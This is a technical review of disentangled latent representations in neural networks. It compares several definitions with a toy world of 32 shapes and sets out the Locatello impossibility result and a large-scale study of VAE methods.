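# Disentanglement of latent concepts in neural networks: definitions, metrics and the case for prototypes

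## Codes, factors and concepts inside a neural network

A neural network turns an image, a sentence or a sound into a list of numbers. Researchers call that list disentangled when separate parts of it carry separate properties of the input, such as one number for an object's colour and another for its size. The usual intuition is that changing one property should change only one part of the list. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) gives the example of a face, where a change in pose should change exactly one component and leave the components for eye colour and hair length unchanged.

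The idea goes back to the early years of deep learning. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hypothesized that the success of machine learning depends on how the data is represented, because some representations hide the causes behind the data more than others do. In their example, an image results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. Overlapping shadows create apparent edges where no object ends. The pixels record only the combined result, and a good representation would separate the causes.

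### A world of 32 objects

Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Disentanglement*, built a simple data set in which every image shows a single flat object in the centre of a plain background. The object is a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, is either small or large, and is red, green, blue or yellow, which gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it takes 12,288 numbers to represent an image that a person can describe in three words. They also varied the shade of each colour at random, so two blue objects can look slightly different.

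An encoder is the part of a network that maps an image's pixel values to a much shorter list of numbers, called the image's code. Each number in the code is a coordinate. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. If the code has three coordinates, every image becomes a point in a three-dimensional space. "Latent" means hidden, since the values do not appear directly in the pixels.

An autoencoder is one way to get an encoder without labels. It pairs the encoder with a decoder, which maps a code back to an image, and trains the two together to reconstruct the original image. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example with 1,500 images of 4,096 pixels each. The encoder narrows each image to 512 values, then 128, then 32, and the decoder expands the 32 values back into an image. Training adjusts about 4.3 million parameters across both halves to reduce the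 mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. Without the narrow middle, the network could simply copy its input.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) changed this scheme by encoding each image as a distribution instead of a point. In its variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a bell curve for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from these curves. The training objective adds to the reconstruction error a penalty that pulls each curve towards a fixed prior with mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information about the images. Storing information in the code therefore increases the penalty, so training keeps it only where it reduces the reconstruction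 error by more than it adds to the penalty.

Most attempts to learn disentangled codes without labels started from VAEs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common method, which is to add a term to the VAE objective that pushes the coordinates towards statistical independence, then use the mean μ as the code.

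### Factors, concepts and coordinates

A factor is a property that varies across the data, such as colour. A concept is a value of a factor, such as blue, that people can name. Terminology varies. Stammer and colleagues call blue a "basic concept" and colour a "category" or "superordinate" concept, and some papers use "concept" for the factor itself.

A coordinate is a number inside a network, and training may or may not have tied it to anything that people have a word for. It could reliably follow an object's colour, or it could follow the amount of blue light in the whole image, which depends on a blue object's size as well as its shade.

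The random shades show that the boundaries of a concept are partly a human choice. In the data set, pale blue and deep blue count as the same colour, which is sensible for sorting toy shapes, but a paint manufacturer would want shade as a separate factor. Stammer and colleagues call concept learning subjective for this reason, since one task may need finer concepts than another. Any claim that a code separates "the" factors of some data therefore depends on which factors someone chose to list.

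### Two codes for the same images

Leave the shades aside and number the values. Shapes run from 0 to 3 (circle, triangle, square, pentagon), sizes are 0 (small) and 1 (large), and colours run from 0 to 3 (red, green, blue, yellow). A separated code simply lists the three values. A mixed code can use the same values in three sums:

- first coordinate: shape + size + colour
- second coordinate: shape − size + colour
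- third coordinate: shape + size − colour

| Object | Separated code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| large blue triangle | (1, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 0) |
| large red triangle | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| small blue triangle | (1, 0, 2) | (3, 3, −1) |
| large blue square | (2, 1, 2) | (5, 3, 1) |

The two codes hold the same information, so a decoder could draw all 32 objects equally well from either. In the mixed code, half the sum of the second and third coordinates gives the shape, half the difference between the first and second gives the size, and half the difference between the first and third gives the colour.

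For a person, the two codes are very different. In the separated code, a 2 in the last place means blue, whatever the object. In the mixed code, a 4 in the first place fits seven objects, including the small yellow triangle, the large green square and the large red pentagon. The mixed code is also harder to edit. To turn the large blue triangle red in the separated code, one overwrites the last number with a 0. Lowering the first number of the mixed code (4, 2, 0) to 2 gives (2, 2, 0), the code of a small green triangle, so a single change alters both size and colour. The mixed code also has no coordinate that one could delete to remove only colour.

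The separated code places the colours on a number line in an order that means nothing. A block of four coordinates, one for each colour, would avoid this. It would also count as separated, as long as only colour affects the block.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the general point with a photograph of a lion printed beside the file's raw hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but only the picture is useful to someone who has to escape the lion.

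Their paper also introduced probes as a tool for measuring this kind of convenience. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a network's internal numbers, without changing the network. Each of Alain and Bengio's probes takes the numbers h at one layer, computes Wh + b with its own weights W and offsets b, and turns the result into a probability for each class. Alain and Bengio attached such probes along ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the input to 31 per cent at the last block before the output. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the gain came entirely from rearranging the information. The same method works on language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes probes placed after each layer to predict, for instance, how many lines a piece of program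 code has.

Probe results need careful interpretation because a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio tested a small network for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers already cut the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. In the toy world, a linear probe could read colour perfectly from both codes, because its weights can undo the sums and differences that mix the factors. Its success would show that colour is present and easy to extract, but not that colour has a coordinate to itself.

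### Why researchers want separated codes

The most immediate hope is that people could interpret the model. If each coordinate stands for one property, a person can inspect the code and see what the network has encoded about an image. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) suggests that recovering the underlying concepts in language models might also help to trace the cause of a hallucination. But the coordinates of a separated code are not labelled. To find out that the third one represents colour, somebody has to vary it and see what changes in the decoder's images. Stammer and colleagues object to many existing methods for this reason, since their codes are continuous and people find them hard to understand without further techniques.

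Another hope is that people could use a separated code to correct a classifier. Suppose every triangle in a training set happened to be blue, and a classifier learned to recognise triangles partly by their colour. With the separated code, a person could remove the colour coordinate from the classifier's input. Stammer and colleagues mention a similar problem in Covid-19 data, where networks can learn to rely on confounding factors, features that merely accompany the disease in the data. They propose that users state rules about the code, such as never to use a certain concept. Removing the colour coordinate works only if it contains all of the colour information and nothing else that the classifier needs. If traces of colour remain in other coordinates, the classifier can still use those traces.

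Researchers also expect a separated code to be reusable with few labels. *Representation Learning* distinguishes disentangling from invariance. A network that only has to name shapes can discard colour, which makes its code useless for any later task that involves colour. Since nobody knows in advance which factors later tasks will need, Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many as possible and discarding as little as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that if a simple function of a few coordinates predicts each factor, a learner can concentrate on those coordinates and needs few examples. Learning "large" from the separated code means finding a threshold on one number, while the mixed code also requires finding the right weighting of two numbers. That takes few extra examples here, where the mixing is linear and there are three coordinates, but it could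 take many more in a code with hundreds of coordinates and a more tangled mixture.

This last claim is the easiest to test, and the best-known test did not support it. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. They then trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's code, and divided the accuracy reached with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy reached with 10,000. A code that reduces the need for labels should score close to 1, but codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this ratio. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim because the classifiers were boosted decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so should benefit from having one factor per coordinate. Locatello and colleagues urge caution, because their models had not reliably produced disentangled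 codes and the study did not test other benefits, such as interpretability and fairness. The result counts against the methods of 2018 more than against separated codes in general. Eight years later, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* still reports that approaches based on generative models, which include VAEs, have not consistently produced representations that are useful in practice.

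Work on scientific data still offers some hope that disentangled representations can be reused. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) argues that to generalise to new treatments, patients or species, a model must separate what all conditions share from what is specific to one of them. It also finds that earlier methods only partly achieve this, because some leave traces of the condition where it should be absent and others let the condition-specific part of the code become uninformative. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) tests a different kind of reuse. It transfers a model trained on artificial images with known factors to real microscopy images without factor labels, and reports good disentanglement there.

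### Supervision short of full labels

The microscopy model learned its factors from images plus weak supervision, which means training information short of full labels. In the toy world, full labels would give the shape, size and colour of the object in every image. A weaker form gives only relations between images, such as the fact that a large blue triangle and a small blue circle have the same colour, without saying that the colour is blue. Stammer and colleagues train on pairs of this kind, a method known as match pairing.

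Such information is often easy to obtain. *Disentangling Factors of Variation in Deep Representation Using Adversarial Training* uses only the knowledge that certain observations belong to the same category, such as several photographs of one object from different viewpoints or several recordings of one speaker. Whoever collected the data already knows this. The model uses it to learn two codes, one for the factors that matter to a given task and one for everything else.

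The "weak" in weak supervision refers to the amount of labelling, and it can obscure how much people must decide before they label any pairs. To say that two objects share a colour, someone must already have decided that colour is a factor and that pale blue and deep blue count as the same value. A network that learns colour from such pairs has recovered a distinction its trainers chose. That may be what they want, but it differs from finding the factors of a new kind of data unaided.

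Anyone who hopes to read or correct a network through its code faces two questions. The first is when a code counts as disentangled, since real codes are rarely as tidy as the separated code or as regular as the mixed one. The second is whether it helps to have the network compare its inputs with prototypes, a small set of stored examples or vectors that stand for concepts such as blue.

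## What it means for a code to be disentangled

Researchers agree on easy cases, such as the separated code for the 32 toy objects, and disagree about much else. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) found little agreement on what counts as a factor, whether a factor should have one coordinate or several, and whether only one choice of axes is right. Researchers have since used at least five definitions, and a code can satisfy one but not another.

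### Statistically independent coordinates

The oldest definition uses only statistics. Horace Barlow and co-workers in 1989 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992 proposed ways to find factorial codes, in which each input has a different code and the coordinates are statistically independent. This means that p(c₁, …, c_K) = p(c₁) × … × p(c_K), so knowing some coordinates doesn't help predict the others.

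If all 32 toy objects are equally common, the separated code, which lists shape, size and colour, is factorial. The mixed code, built from sums and differences of the same three numbers, is not factorial because its first two coordinates depend on each other. They are either equal or differ by 2, so when the first is 4, the second can only be 4 or 2.

But a factorial code can still mix factors. Suppose we scramble the separated code by keeping shape and size as they are and replacing the colour number with the remainder of shape + colour after division by 4. The large blue triangle changes from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 3), and the large blue square becomes (2, 1, 0). Every object still has its own code in this scrambled code, and the coordinates are independent because the four remainders are equally common for every shape. But changing the shape changes two coordinates, and a 3 in the last place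 could mean a yellow circle, a blue triangle, a green square or a red pentagon.

A code can also separate the factors perfectly without being factorial, meaning that its coordinates are statistically independent. If three-quarters of the triangles in the data are blue, but a smaller share of the other shapes are, the shape and colour coordinates of the separated code become dependent even though the encoder hasn't changed. A training method that requires independent coordinates would therefore rule out the separated code. This is a problem for the VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues tested, which push the coordinates towards independence.

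### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Bengio and colleagues, describing disentangling informally, wrote that different factors tend to change independently of each other and that only a few change at a time in a sequence of real-world inputs. The condition in *Deep Learning of Representations* requires that a simple function of a few coordinates predict each factor, but it doesn't limit how many factors may affect one coordinate. The code (shape + colour, colour, size) would qualify even though its first number responds to two factors, because subtracting the second number from the first gives the shape.

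Two groups working independently split the idea into essentially the same three properties: Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, and Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, they are:

- **Modularity:** each coordinate conveys information about at most one factor.
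- **Compactness:** only one or a few coordinates carry a given factor.
- **Explicitness:** a simple mapping, such as a linear one, gives the value of each factor from the code.

Eastwood and Williams call the same properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so their "disentanglement" means only modularity. Their "completeness" is stricter than compactness because it requires a single coordinate for each factor.

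The mixed code is explicit, because simple sums and differences recover every factor. It is not modular, since all three factors affect each coordinate, and it is not fully compact, since reading any factor takes two coordinates. A code that lists only shape and size is modular but not explicit, because it omits colour. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore use explicitness to check that a code covers all the factors.

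Whether a code is explicit depends on the tool used to read it. A linear probe that picks one of four colours succeeds on the colour coordinate of the separated code, but Ridgeway and Mozer use a separate yes-or-no linear classifier for each value of a factor. If red, green, blue and yellow are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, no single threshold separates green or blue from the other colours, so the classifiers for those two fail. Giving each colour its own coordinate solves this but makes the code less compact. Eastwood and Williams likewise note that a linear regression can extract only what the code represents explicitly, whereas a more powerful one can also undo complicated mixtures.

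Ridgeway and Mozer treat modularity and explicitness as the defining properties and leave out compactness for two reasons. First, a network that must find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck in a poor one during training, while a code with some redundancy allows many equivalent solutions. Second, some factors, such as orientation, do not fit naturally on one coordinate.

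### Recovering the true factors

Work on independent component analysis, a family of statistical methods for unmixing signals, led to a definition of disentanglement based on recovering the true factors behind the data. It assumes that these factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), produce each input x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(z). The encoder f maps x to a code. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) states the standard definition: the encoder identifies the factors up to a class 𝒢 of transformations if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in 𝒢. The class specifies which differences between the code and the true factors count as harmless. Three classes are common.

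- **Reordering and rescaling:** h(z) = PDz. The diagonal matrix D multiplies each factor by a constant, and the permutation matrix P changes their order.
- **Elementwise nonlinear:** h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d))). Here π reorders the factors, and each h_j is a smooth invertible function of a single factor.
- **Affine:** h(z) = Az + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b is a list of offsets. This class allows the factors to mix.

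A code can put colour first and double it, reverse the sign of size and put shape last, so that the large blue triangle, (1, 1, 2), becomes (4, −1, 1). This code still recovers the factors in the strictest sense. A code that cubes the colour number, so that the four colours sit at 0, 1, 8 and 27, recovers them only up to the elementwise class. The mixed code recovers them only up to the affine class, with (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) as the rows of A. A code in which every coordinate mixes every factor would therefore satisfy a guarantee of recovery up to affine transformations.

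These classes suit quantities better than categories. A smooth invertible function of one number either keeps or reverses the order of its values. Suppose the colours red, green, blue and yellow are numbered 1 to 4, and an encoder swaps the numbers for green and blue. The original order was arbitrary, so the swap doesn't matter, but the new code falls outside all three classes.

The definition also assumes as many coordinates as factors, which is rarely true of a large pretrained network. Eastwood and Williams allow extra coordinates if they are irrelevant to every factor. Joshi and colleagues extend the definition further, to encoders that identify a subset of the factors. Some set of coordinates, one per factor in the subset, must recover those factors up to the chosen class, and the other coordinates are unconstrained.

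### Symmetries

Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of changes to the world. For example, moving an apple from a table to a bag changes its position but not what it is. They use the term "symmetry transformation" for a change that leaves certain properties the same, and use group theory to describe how such changes combine.

One change in the toy world moves the colour on by one place, from red to green, green to blue, blue to yellow and yellow back to red. Doing this twice or three times gives two further changes, and doing it four times is the same as doing nothing. These four changes form a group, which is a set of transformations where doing any two in succession gives a member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. (The general definition also requires that (ab)c = a(bc), which always holds for transformations done in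 succession.) The group's action is the rule for what each transformation does to each object. A group with the same structure can act on shapes, from circle to triangle to square to pentagon and back to circle. The group for size has two transformations, one that keeps the size and one that swaps it.

A direct product combines such groups. Its members are triples of one shape change, one size change and one colour change, and they combine entry by entry. The toy world's full group has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 members. Stepping the colour and then swapping the size gives the same result as doing them in the opposite order, and changes from different components commute in any direct product. A later review, *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022), gives the example of three tables with a cube and a pyramid on each. The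 order of two rearrangements of the cubes can matter, but it never matters whether the cubes or the pyramids are moved first. The review contrasts this with the eight turns and flips of a square picture. Each is a rotation with or without a flip, but turning and then flipping generally differs from flipping and then turning, so the group is not the direct product of its turns and its flips.

Let f be the whole route from a state of the world, through an image of it, to a code. The code is disentangled with respect to a given split of the group if it meets three conditions:

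1. The group acts on the codes as well, so every transformation has a definite effect on a code.
2. For every transformation g and every state w, f(g·w) = g·f(w). Changing the object and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it and then changing the code. This property is called equivariance.
3. The space of codes splits into subspaces, one for each component of the group, and each component changes only its own subspace.

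The separated code meets all three conditions. The large blue triangle has code (1, 1, 2). Changing its colour by one step gives a large yellow triangle, which has code (1, 1, 3). Adding 1 to the last number of the blue triangle's code, with 3 wrapping around to 0, gives the same result.

The mixed code passes too. It equals shape × (1, 1, 1) + size × (1, −1, 1) + colour × (1, 1, −1), so each factor has its own direction in the space of codes. Subtracting 2 × (1, 1, −1) from (4, 2, 0), the code of the large blue triangle, gives (2, 0, 2), the code of the large red triangle. No coordinate encodes colour alone, but Higgins and colleagues state that the subspaces need not line up with the coordinates. This part of their definition conflicts with modularity, and it means that a disentangled code may not be readable one coordinate at a time.

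Higgins and colleagues also define a linear version, in which every transformation acts on the code through multiplication by a matrix. They expect this to make the effects of changes easier to learn. In the toy world, the four colours can sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that each colour step is a quarter turn, which a matrix can perform. Numbering the colours 0 to 3 would not work, because adding 1 and returning to 0 after 3 is not multiplication by a matrix. A linear code for the toy world therefore needs two coordinates for colour, two for shape, and one for size, with small and large at −1 and +1.

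Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved a similar result for a disc that moves on a plane and reappears at the opposite side whenever it crosses an edge. Two numbers can describe its position, but a linear disentangled code needs four. When they trained a variant of the VAE with four latent coordinates on images of this world, it used only two.

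Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also proved that still images cannot determine how the symmetries act. In their example, an agent changes colour along a hue axis, and the order could be red, green, blue or red, blue, green. Both orders produce the same set of images. The toy world's four colours can follow one another around a cycle in six different orders, and the 32 pictures fit all six, so the colour step described earlier was a human addition to the data. They conclude that a learner needs transitions, meaning records of an image, an action and the image that follows. The actions must also be reversible, because symmetries are, and this rules out actions such as eating an item, which the agent cannot restore.

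### Interventions

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) begins by defining disentanglement for the process that generates the data. The process is disentangled when no factor causes another, although factors may share causes. In the paper's notation, Gᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ, Nᵢ) and X = g(G, N_X), where each factor Gᵢ depends on some shared causes Cᵢ and its own noise Nᵢ, and the observation X depends on all the factors and further noise N_X.

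Their example of a shared cause is a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Colour and shape are then correlated in the data, but repainting an object does not change its shape. In symbols, p(shape | do(colour = blue)) = p(shape), even where p(shape | colour = blue) differs from p(shape). The "do" means that somebody sets the colour rather than just observing it.

The same operation gives a test for codes. Suppose that a coordinate Z is meant to carry the factor Gᵢ. Hold that factor at some value gᵢ, and set the other factors, G_J, to any values g_J. The average of Z should not move:

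E[Z | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)] = E[Z | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G_J = g_J)] for every choice of g_J.

A constant coordinate would pass this test without carrying any information, so Z must also carry the information about its factor. The test also applies to a group of coordinates that together carry one factor.

This requirement resembles modularity, but it covers every setting of the other factors, including rare ones. Suter and colleagues found that one coordinate of a trained VAE followed object size closely and scored well on measures of modularity, but still shifted noticeably when the objects' position or orientation changed. If a robot used only a few coordinates for grasping, such a shift could cause errors that an average over typical images would hide.

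The test can use recorded data instead of repainted objects, as long as the data are labelled and include every combination of factors. Suter and colleagues show how to estimate the effect of an intervention from such data by averaging over the other factors in their usual proportions. But if the printer has never made a red triangle, we can't estimate from the data how the encoder would respond to one.

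### Hard cases

Suppose the factors are an object's horizontal position x and vertical position y, and the code is ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2), which gives the position along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Moving the object sideways changes both coordinates of the code, so the code fails modularity and the interventional test. It recovers the factors only up to an affine transformation. It does satisfy the symmetry definition of Higgins and colleagues, which allows any rotation of the position axes.

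Whether the rotated coordinates are statistically independent depends on the data. If x and y follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, the rotated coordinates are also independent. If x and y are spread evenly over a square, the rotated coordinates are dependent, because the first reaches its largest possible value only at one corner, where the second must be 0. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that the normal case limits their framework. When such factors enter the data only through a linear combination, no method can tell the original axes from rotated ones, so modularity and compactness scores reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

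The direction an object faces lies on a circle, so 359 degrees is almost the same as 1 degree. A single coordinate from 0 to 360 puts these two directions at opposite ends. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close together, which is why Ridgeway and Mozer do not require compactness. In networks that Eastwood and Williams trained on images of a teapot, several coordinates came to resemble the sine and cosine of the teapot's direction.

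The pair is modular, since only θ affects it, but its two numbers are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1. Neither number alone determines θ, so the pair also doesn't meet the definition based on recovery up to reordering and rescaling, or the elementwise definition, even as extended by Joshi and colleagues. It does satisfy the linear symmetry definition. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2022) represents a rotating object by a point on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Suter and colleagues also allow such pairs.

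Under the symmetry definition, an object's orientation in three dimensions needs a single block, rather than one for each axis, because the result of turning the object about different axes depends on the order of the turns. Suppose an arrow points straight up. A 90-degree turn about the left–right axis lays it along the front–back axis, and a turn about the front–back axis then leaves it there. If the same two turns are made in the opposite order, the arrow ends up along the left–right axis. The group of rotations is therefore not a direct product of turns about the three axes, as separate blocks would require. Colour can still have a block of its own.

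None of the other definitions has this requirement. If the range of orientations is limited so that each has only one set of three angles, a code that lists those angles is modular and recovers them. It is also factorial if the angles vary independently, and it passes the interventional test if someone can set each angle separately. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is counterintuitive here, but they argue that the three angles are factors of variation that are not independent.

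**Correlated factors.** If most triangles are blue, the separated code fails the test of independence. It still meets the definition based on recovering the factors exactly, which does not depend on how common each object is. It also passes the interventional test, which allows factors to share causes. The symmetry definition does not depend on frequency either, but it requires every combination to exist. If red triangles were impossible, some colour steps would lead to no object, and the group could no longer act on this world.

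Modularity can be read in two ways here. Ridgeway and Mozer write that a modular coordinate conveys information about at most one factor. The shape coordinate violates this definition if it is taken literally, because anyone who reads "triangle" from the coordinate can guess "blue". Eastwood and Williams also describe modularity as a coordinate responding only to changes in a single factor. The separated code is still modular in this second sense, which is the better one for anyone who cares more about the encoder than about the data set.

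Eastwood and Williams treated the amounts of red, green and blue in their teapots as three separate factors. A painter would more likely describe colour by hue, saturation and brightness. Each description is a nonlinear mixture of the other, so a code that is modular for one is not modular for the other, and no affine transformation converts between them. The result of the interventional test depends on which three values someone can set. Under the symmetry definition, colour is a single block, and either description is an acceptable basis for it.

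Statistical independence does not determine which description of color is correct either. In the teapot images, red, green and blue vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Brightness is usually defined as the largest of the three values, and the other two are spread evenly between 0 and that value. Saturation depends only on the ratio of the smallest value to the largest, so it is independent of brightness. Hue depends on the order of the three values and on where the middle one falls between the other two, so it is independent of both brightness and saturation. Hue, saturation and brightness are therefore as independent of one another as red, green and blue are.

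Joshi and colleagues describe a current flowing through a resistor while instruments measure the temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature through R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀, α and T₀ are constants, and Ohm's law gives V = IR. T and I determine R and V, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A correlation between T and I, such as a thermostat might produce, would not remove another degree of freedom, because each could still vary somewhat without the other.

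The code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) recovers temperature, resistance, current and voltage up to rescaling, but it fails the other definitions. Its coordinates are dependent, and the resistance can be computed exactly from the temperature coordinate. No transformation changes the voltage without changing at least one of the other three quantities. Since temperature affects resistance, the four quantities also break Suter and colleagues' rule that factors must not cause each other.

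The shorter code (T, I) satisfies every definition if T and I are the only factors listed and they vary independently. If all four quantities are listed, the same code recovers only two of them, even though a reader could calculate the other two from T and I. The extended definition identifies which factors a code recovers, but judging whether the missing ones matter also requires knowing the laws of the circuit.

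| Case | Independent coordinates | Modularity | Recovery up to reordering and rescaling | Symmetry | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions, rotated by 45 degrees | only for some data, such as equal bell curves | no | no (affine: yes) | yes | no |
| Orientation as sine and cosine | no | yes, but not compact | no | yes, including the linear version | yes, as a pair |
| 3D rotation as three angles | yes, if the angles vary independently | yes | yes, over a limited range | no | yes, if each angle can be set separately |
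| Separated code, correlated factors | no | depends on the reading | yes | yes, if all combinations exist | yes |
| Red–green–blue or hue–saturation–brightness | both, for evenly spread colours | only the one listed as factors | only the one listed as factors | both, as one colour block | only the one listed as factors |
| Circuit, code for T, R, I and V | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Circuit, code for T and I | yes, if T and I are independent | yes, if only T and I are listed | yes, if only T and I are listed | yes | yes |

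### Where the list of factors comes from

Most of these verdicts depend on a list of factors that somebody wrote before looking at the code, because modularity, recovery and the interventional test all compare the code with named factors. Listing the factors is easy for artificial data, since whoever wrote the program that draws the images also chose them. For the circuit, it requires judgement. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone.

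The symmetry definition replaces the list of factors with a split of the group, but someone still has to choose the split. The toy world's group can also be split into size swaps, colour steps and a combined change that moves the shape one step forward and the colour one step back. These changes commute, and together they generate all 32 transformations. Under this split, the scrambled code from the start of the section is perfectly disentangled. The combined change affects only the first coordinate, because it leaves the remainder of shape + colour unchanged, and a colour step affects only the last.

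Higgins and colleagues call such splits possible but not natural, and their definition assumes that a useful split is given. They hope that agents could discover natural splits by acting in the world. In practice, researchers have often supplied the split themselves. For example, the training method of Tonnaer and colleagues requires the group and its split in advance, which they describe as a relatively strong assumption.

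Only statistical independence needs neither a list nor a split, so it cannot distinguish the scrambled code from the separated one when all the objects are equally common. Preferring the separated code requires deciding that colour is a factor and the remainder of shape + colour is not.

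## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the disentangled code

Continuous factors pose the same problem as the scrambled code, and a rotation is enough to show why.

### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose two factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A decoder g draws the image x = g(z₁, z₂). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example of an object's position:

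u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of the two factors is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotation preserves that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and it also preserves area. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂, and are also independent standard normal variables.

A second decoder can draw the same images from the rotated coordinates, each of which mixes both factors, by first turning the axes back: g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2). Given independent standard normal inputs, g and g′ produce the same images with the same probabilities, so both would fit even an unlimited supply of unlabelled images equally well.

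Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this rotation in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* to explain why an ordinary VAE is not guaranteed to find the true factors. Training can make the distribution of generated images match the data without determining which code belongs to which image.

### The general theorem

A rotation can mix normally distributed factors without changing their joint distribution because that distribution is rotationally symmetric. This fails for factors spread evenly over a square, where a 45-degree rotation makes the coordinates dependent. But Locatello and colleagues proved that the distribution cannot identify the true axes for any two or more independent factors with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). For every such distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet almost everywhere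 every coordinate of f(z) changes with every factor.

The proof constructs f by turning the factors into normal variables, rotating those and turning them back:

1. Replace each factor's value by the share of the data that lies below it. This gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each number to the value at the same position in a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the list by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances as a rotation does, with no zero entries. The result is again a list of independent standard normal variables.
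4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors. With two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24). If only the second factor changes, rising to 0.84, the result is (0.92, 0.50), so both coordinates change. The new coordinates still fill the square evenly. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, each giving another code that mixes the factors but keeps this even spread.

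Suppose an encoder recovers z perfectly. The factors f(z) could equally have generated the same images, and the encoder's code is completely entangled with respect to f(z). A method that uses only images cannot determine whether the true factors are z or f(z).

The theorem does not cover every case. It assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones, and that they have a density, which discrete factors do not. It also places no restriction on how the factors produce images. If real images are produced in some special way, a method that assumes this may find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues call such assumptions inductive biases, and conclude that a method needs them for both the model and the data.

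Similar results are older than deep learning. In 1994, Pierre Comon showed that independent component analysis can recover independent, non-normal signals from linear mixtures. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this generally fails for nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues describe their contribution as explicitly constructing codes in which every coordinate mixes every factor.

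### What 12,000 models showed

A method could still happen to have the right biases for the images people use. Locatello and colleagues trained six VAE methods at six strengths of the added penalty, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. This produced 1,800 models for each of the seven data sets. Every model had the same network architecture and ten coordinates. The data included simple flat shapes, cars, coloured objects in a room, and harder versions of the flat shapes with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

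On average, the choice of method accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59 per cent, and the random seed for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The range of settings was fixed in advance, and some methods might have done better with settings outside it, but the seed would still have affected the scores.

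This would matter less if one could train many models and keep the best, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise it without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the full VAE objective tracked disentanglement consistently. They also tried choosing the setting that scored best on a labelled data set and using it elsewhere. On the same data and metric, but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. On a different data set the figure was 59.3 per cent, and with a different metric as well it was 54.9 per cent, little better than a coin toss. (The metrics themselves agreed only in part.)

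The penalties removed correlations between coordinates in codes sampled from the encoder's bell curves. But the means of those curves, which are used as the code in practice, generally became more dependent on one another as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was one method that penalises correlations between the means directly.

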